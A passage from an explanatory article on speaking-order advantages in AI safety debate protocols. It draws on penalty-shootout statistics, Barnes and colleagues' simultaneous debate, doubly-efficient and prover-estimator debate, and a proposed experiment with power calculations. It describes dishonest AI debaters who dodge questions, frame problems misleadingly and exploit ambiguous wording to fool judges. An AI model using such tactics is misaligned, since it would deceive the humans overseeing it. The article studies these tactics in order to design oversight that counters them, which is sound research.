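| Rudi and colleagues | 1,623 | 54.7% | 53.5% |
| Pipke | 7,116 | 50.2% | 51.7% |
| van Ours and van Tuijl, up to 2007 | 143 | 63% | 62% |
| van Ours and van Tuijl, since 2008 | 148 | 53% | 61% |

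With 129 shootouts, only a win rate close to 60% is statistically significant. A small real advantage would reach that threshold only if chance exaggerated it, which is one reason to distrust the original figure. The apparent decline in the Netherlands may also be due to chance, because the two periods don't differ significantly (p is about 0.08).

Pipke's data rule out an advantage of more than 1.8 percentage points in either direction, even after the addition of older shootouts. But most of the shootouts in the data took place after 2003, when teams could choose the order. In the 540 earlier shootouts that Pipke cites, where the coin toss alone decided the order, the first team won 53.3% of the time, with a margin of error of about four points. Rudi and colleagues could establish the kicking order for only 36% of the shootouts they identified. A large advantage now looks unlikely, but a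 small one remains possible when the order is assigned at random. The original figure still appears in popular accounts such as IESE Insight's *What penalty shootouts teach us about pressure at work*, which puts the first team's win rate above 60%.

The evidence that ABBA helps is even weaker. Rudi and colleagues used past shootouts to estimate the probabilities of score changes in each round, then reversed them for the rounds in which the other team would kick first. In this model, the first team's win rate fell from 54.3% to 50.4%. A more elaborate sequence, ABBABAAB, overcorrected, reducing the win rate to 47.8%. In 44 real shootouts with the ABBA order, Pipke found that the first team won 25, or 56.8%, which is consistent with either no advantage or a large one. IFAB, which sets football's rules, dropped ABBA in 2018, mainly because the procedure was complex.

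Cohen-Zada, Krumer and Shapir (2018) point out in *Testing the effect of serve order in tennis tiebreak* that the serving order in a tennis tiebreak is the closest real tournaments come to such a sequence. Pipke cites a study by Da Silva and colleagues that found a first-mover advantage of 59 to 41 in football shootouts and none in tennis tiebreaks. That fits the case for alternating, but the two sports differ in many ways besides the order of play.

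Even good evidence from sport wouldn't settle the question for debate, because two consecutive turns in a debate amount to one long turn, while two consecutive kicks remain separate. A two-round ABBA debate is therefore an ABA debate in which Bob's turn is twice as long and Alice has the last word. Adding rounds doesn't help, because somebody always speaks last. The designer still has to balance the last word by drawing lots for who plays Alice.

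### Arguing at once, objecting at once

The 2019 experiments of Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI led to a more thorough symmetry between the two sides. In their early debates, people took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text. Dishonest debaters often dodged questions and controlled how the judge saw the problem by breaking it down in a misleading way and then making claims that were individually true. An honest debater who could only attack that breakdown did worse than one who had presented their own case.

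Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, worried that attack and defence might be unequal, as they are in policy debate. The team was also guarding against a possible advantage from moving first or last, though it had not measured one. It therefore wanted the debaters to move simultaneously, and each to make a case and attack the other's.

In the resulting design, each debater writes an argument of two to four claims in at most 250 characters, and both write at the same time. They then object to parts of each other's arguments, again simultaneously and with the same limit. The rules for conceding and challenging objections narrow the debate, round by round, to one small dispute that decides it.

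In one example, the dishonest debater claims that there are 9 prime numbers up to 20, and the honest one objects that there are 8. In the next round they dispute whether there are 5 or 4 primes up to 10, and in the last, whether there are 2 or 1 between 5 and 10. The judge can check that last question by hand and find that 7 is the only one.

The dishonest debater can use the ambiguity of "between" to escape refutation, because counting 5 as well would make the answer 2. To prevent this, cross-examination lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy hasn't seen anything written since, so it can't adjust its definition to the latest attack. In this example, it answers that "between 5 and 10" excludes 5. If it had included 5, the honest debater could have shown that the dishonest argument counted 5 twice. Cross-examination therefore removes part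 of the advantage of speaking late.

Questioning an earlier copy of a debater is easy with language models, since deleting the later messages recreates that copy. For human debaters, Barnes and colleagues suggest teams of two, in which one partner leaves the room and later answers the question knowing only the earlier part of the debate.

One column of text is still on the left and the other on the right, so swapping their positions remains useful. The choice of which objection to pursue is another asymmetry. Barnes and colleagues had no settled rule for this and let the dishonest debater choose, to make the test as hard as possible. In real use nobody knows which debater is dishonest, so the designer needs another rule, such as a random draw.

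The biggest drawback comes from deciding the whole debate on one small claim, because an honest debater may not know which step of a very long argument to attack.

### Doubly-efficient debate

Treating both debaters alike suits an experiment that compares two answers. In training, however, developers may want only one debater to produce answers and the other to check them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) designed a protocol with these unequal roles and proved that an honest debater can still win.

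Alice works through a problem step by step in front of Bob. After each step, Bob can either let her continue or stop the debate to dispute that step. If he stops it, the judge checks only that step against human judgement. If he never does, Alice's answer stands.

Suppose the question is whether caffeine helps students learn, and Alice is reviewing the published studies. She excludes one, saying there is a 75% chance that a person would find a serious flaw in it. Bob disagrees and stops her. Human raters then look at the study. Alice wins if the share who find a serious flaw is close enough to 75%. Otherwise, Bob wins.

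Bob moves last, but he can't use that move to make a misleading speech, because the verdict comes from checking the step. He loses if he stops Alice at a correct step, and wins if the step is false. When human judgements don't vary, the honest debater always wins, whatever the other does. When they do vary, the honest debater wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate raises that figure. The proof covers an honest Alice and an honest Bob separately, so these results hold for either debater.

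The debaters move simultaneously at the one point in the protocol where order would matter. They need a random number to simulate an uncertain human answer. If Bob saw Alice's number before choosing his own, he could steer the result, so each picks a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two and keep the part after the decimal point, which is random as long as one of them picked at random.

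The guarantee takes a lot of work to obtain, because Alice has to write out an argument that a person could in principle check from start to finish. The constants in the proof are also far from practical. Even if the final answer is no more sensitive than the individual judgements, the published formula requires roughly 20 million human judgements of the disputed step.

The proof doesn't cover the AB design of Kenton and colleagues, whose judge reads Bob's whole critique and can fall for it.

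### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem of long arguments that contain a flaw nobody can find. Bob, the estimator, only estimates how likely each part of the argument is to be true and no longer has to find the flaw.

1. Alice states an answer, and Bob gives a probability that the claim in question is true.
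2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims that together settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims.
4. Alice gains if these contradict Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if they contradict it in the other direction.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the process repeats on it. At the lowest level, human judgement takes the place of Bob's new estimates.

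Alice goes first and also chooses where to look after seeing Bob's numbers. In feature debate, that kind of choice is what gives the last speaker power. Here the scoring limits what she can gain from it. Suppose Alice has hidden one false subclaim among ten and neither debater can tell which it is. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one and says that 90% is too high. If the human judge finds it false, she gains 0.9, and if it is true, she loses 0.1. On average she gets

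0.1 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.

Alice can profit only if she knows something about the subclaims that is missing from Bob's probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that keeps her average profit from such knowledge small and doesn't require vastly more computation than hers.

The main theorem gives a lower bound on an honest Alice's reward and an upper bound on a less honest Alice's. Both depend on d, the number of times she splits a claim, and ρ, which measures how sensitive the argument is to small errors. An honest Alice who can answer every subclaim earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any Bob. An Alice who is right a share s of the time earns at most s/ρ^(d+1), plus a small error term, against a good Bob. With ρ = 2 and d = 2, the honest Alice earns at least 0.125, while one who is right 60% of the time earns at most about 0.075,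 so training can reward her for being right.

The order of training matters as well as the order of moves. The result assumes that Alice settles on a strategy and Bob then finds his best response to it. An honest Alice can commit first because her strategy works against every Bob. Bob has to adapt because his strategy is built around a particular Alice. At such an equilibrium, Alice answers correctly almost all the time.

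This protection also causes some correct arguments to lose. If Bob's probability for each subclaim is off by at most ε, the chance of reaching a different conclusion must be at most ρε. If a drug worked in two-thirds of its studies, the claim that it worked in most of them has ρ = 4. For the claim that all ten crates in a shipment are undamaged, ρ is 10, because ten separate errors can add up. An honest Alice's guaranteed reward is then only 0.01, even if she splits the claim just once. Bob can defeat a delicate but correct argument by giving many subclaims slightly low probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because such arguments look the same as false ones under the protocol, and rejecting both is safer.

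An earlier version of the paper defined this sensitivity in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 revision corrects the error. The results remain theoretical, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave adapting the protocol to language models for later experiments. In another line of work, *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols in which a single AI system has to prove its answer, with no opponent to speak before or after it.

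### A test that separates the influences

No AI debate experiment so far has independently varied which debater is right, which speaks last and which the judge reads first. A test could do so with only eight statements per question.

1. The experimenter picks questions with known answers and draws lots for which debater defends the true one. A separate draw decides which debater the judge sees as "A".
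2. Alice and Bob write two rounds simultaneously.
3. Each writes a closing statement without seeing the other's.
4. Each then writes an alternative closing statement that replies to the other's first version.

With these statements, the same debate can end with Bob replying to Alice's closing statement, Alice replying to Bob's, or neither replying. For each ending, half the judges see Alice first in the opening two rounds and half see Bob first. When neither replies, the experimenter can also swap the order of the closing statements. A human judge should read only one version of a debate, and an AI judge should start afresh for each version.

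| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| How often the replying side wins | The reply and the last place on the page together |
| How often the lower closing statement wins when neither replies | The last place on the page alone |
| The difference between those two win rates | The value of reading and answering the opponent's closing statement |
| How often the side shown first in the opening rounds wins | Display order |

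Including debates that end without replies also shows which side the last word helps more. Suppose judges are right 70% of the time when neither side replies, 80% when only the truthful side replies and 55% when only the liar does. The last word then helps the truthful side by 10 percentage points and the liar by 15. If the experimenter gives each side an equal chance of getting the last word, average accuracy is 67.5%, slightly lower than with no reply.

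Debaters shouldn't know, when they write their first versions, which ending a judge will see. The test therefore measures the value of a reply, but not what debaters might do if they could plan for one. To measure that, the experimenter would have to announce the order at the start and run complete debates in both orders.

The number of debates needed depends on the size of the effect. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power), the approximate number is

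n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / δ² ≈ 1.96 / δ²,

where δ is the distance between the true win rate and 50%.

| True win rate by position | Debates needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | About 190 |
| 55% | About 780 |
| 52.5% | About 3,100 |
| 51.1%, as for the last option in the telephone polls | About 16,200 |

Rudi and colleagues say it takes about 600 shootouts to distinguish a 55% win rate from 50%, which matches a one-sided test. A two-sided test is safer for debate because earlier results disagree on which position has the advantage. With a two-sided test, the 290 debates per pairing in the 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues were enough to reliably detect a win rate of about 58%, but not 55%.

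These numbers assume independent debates, but the debates in Liu and colleagues' detective-story experiment were not independent, since its 369 verdicts came from only four stories. If verdicts on the same story have a correlation of 0.05, the 369 verdicts give about as much information on speaking order as 66 independent ones.

Debating each question in both orders cancels out the question's difficulty. If the same answer wins in both orders on 70% of questions, about 235 questions, or 470 debates, are enough to detect a 55% win rate for one speaking position. Isolating the value of the reply takes more debates. Distinguishing a 55% win rate with replies from 50% without them requires about 1,570 independent debates with replies and 1,570 without.
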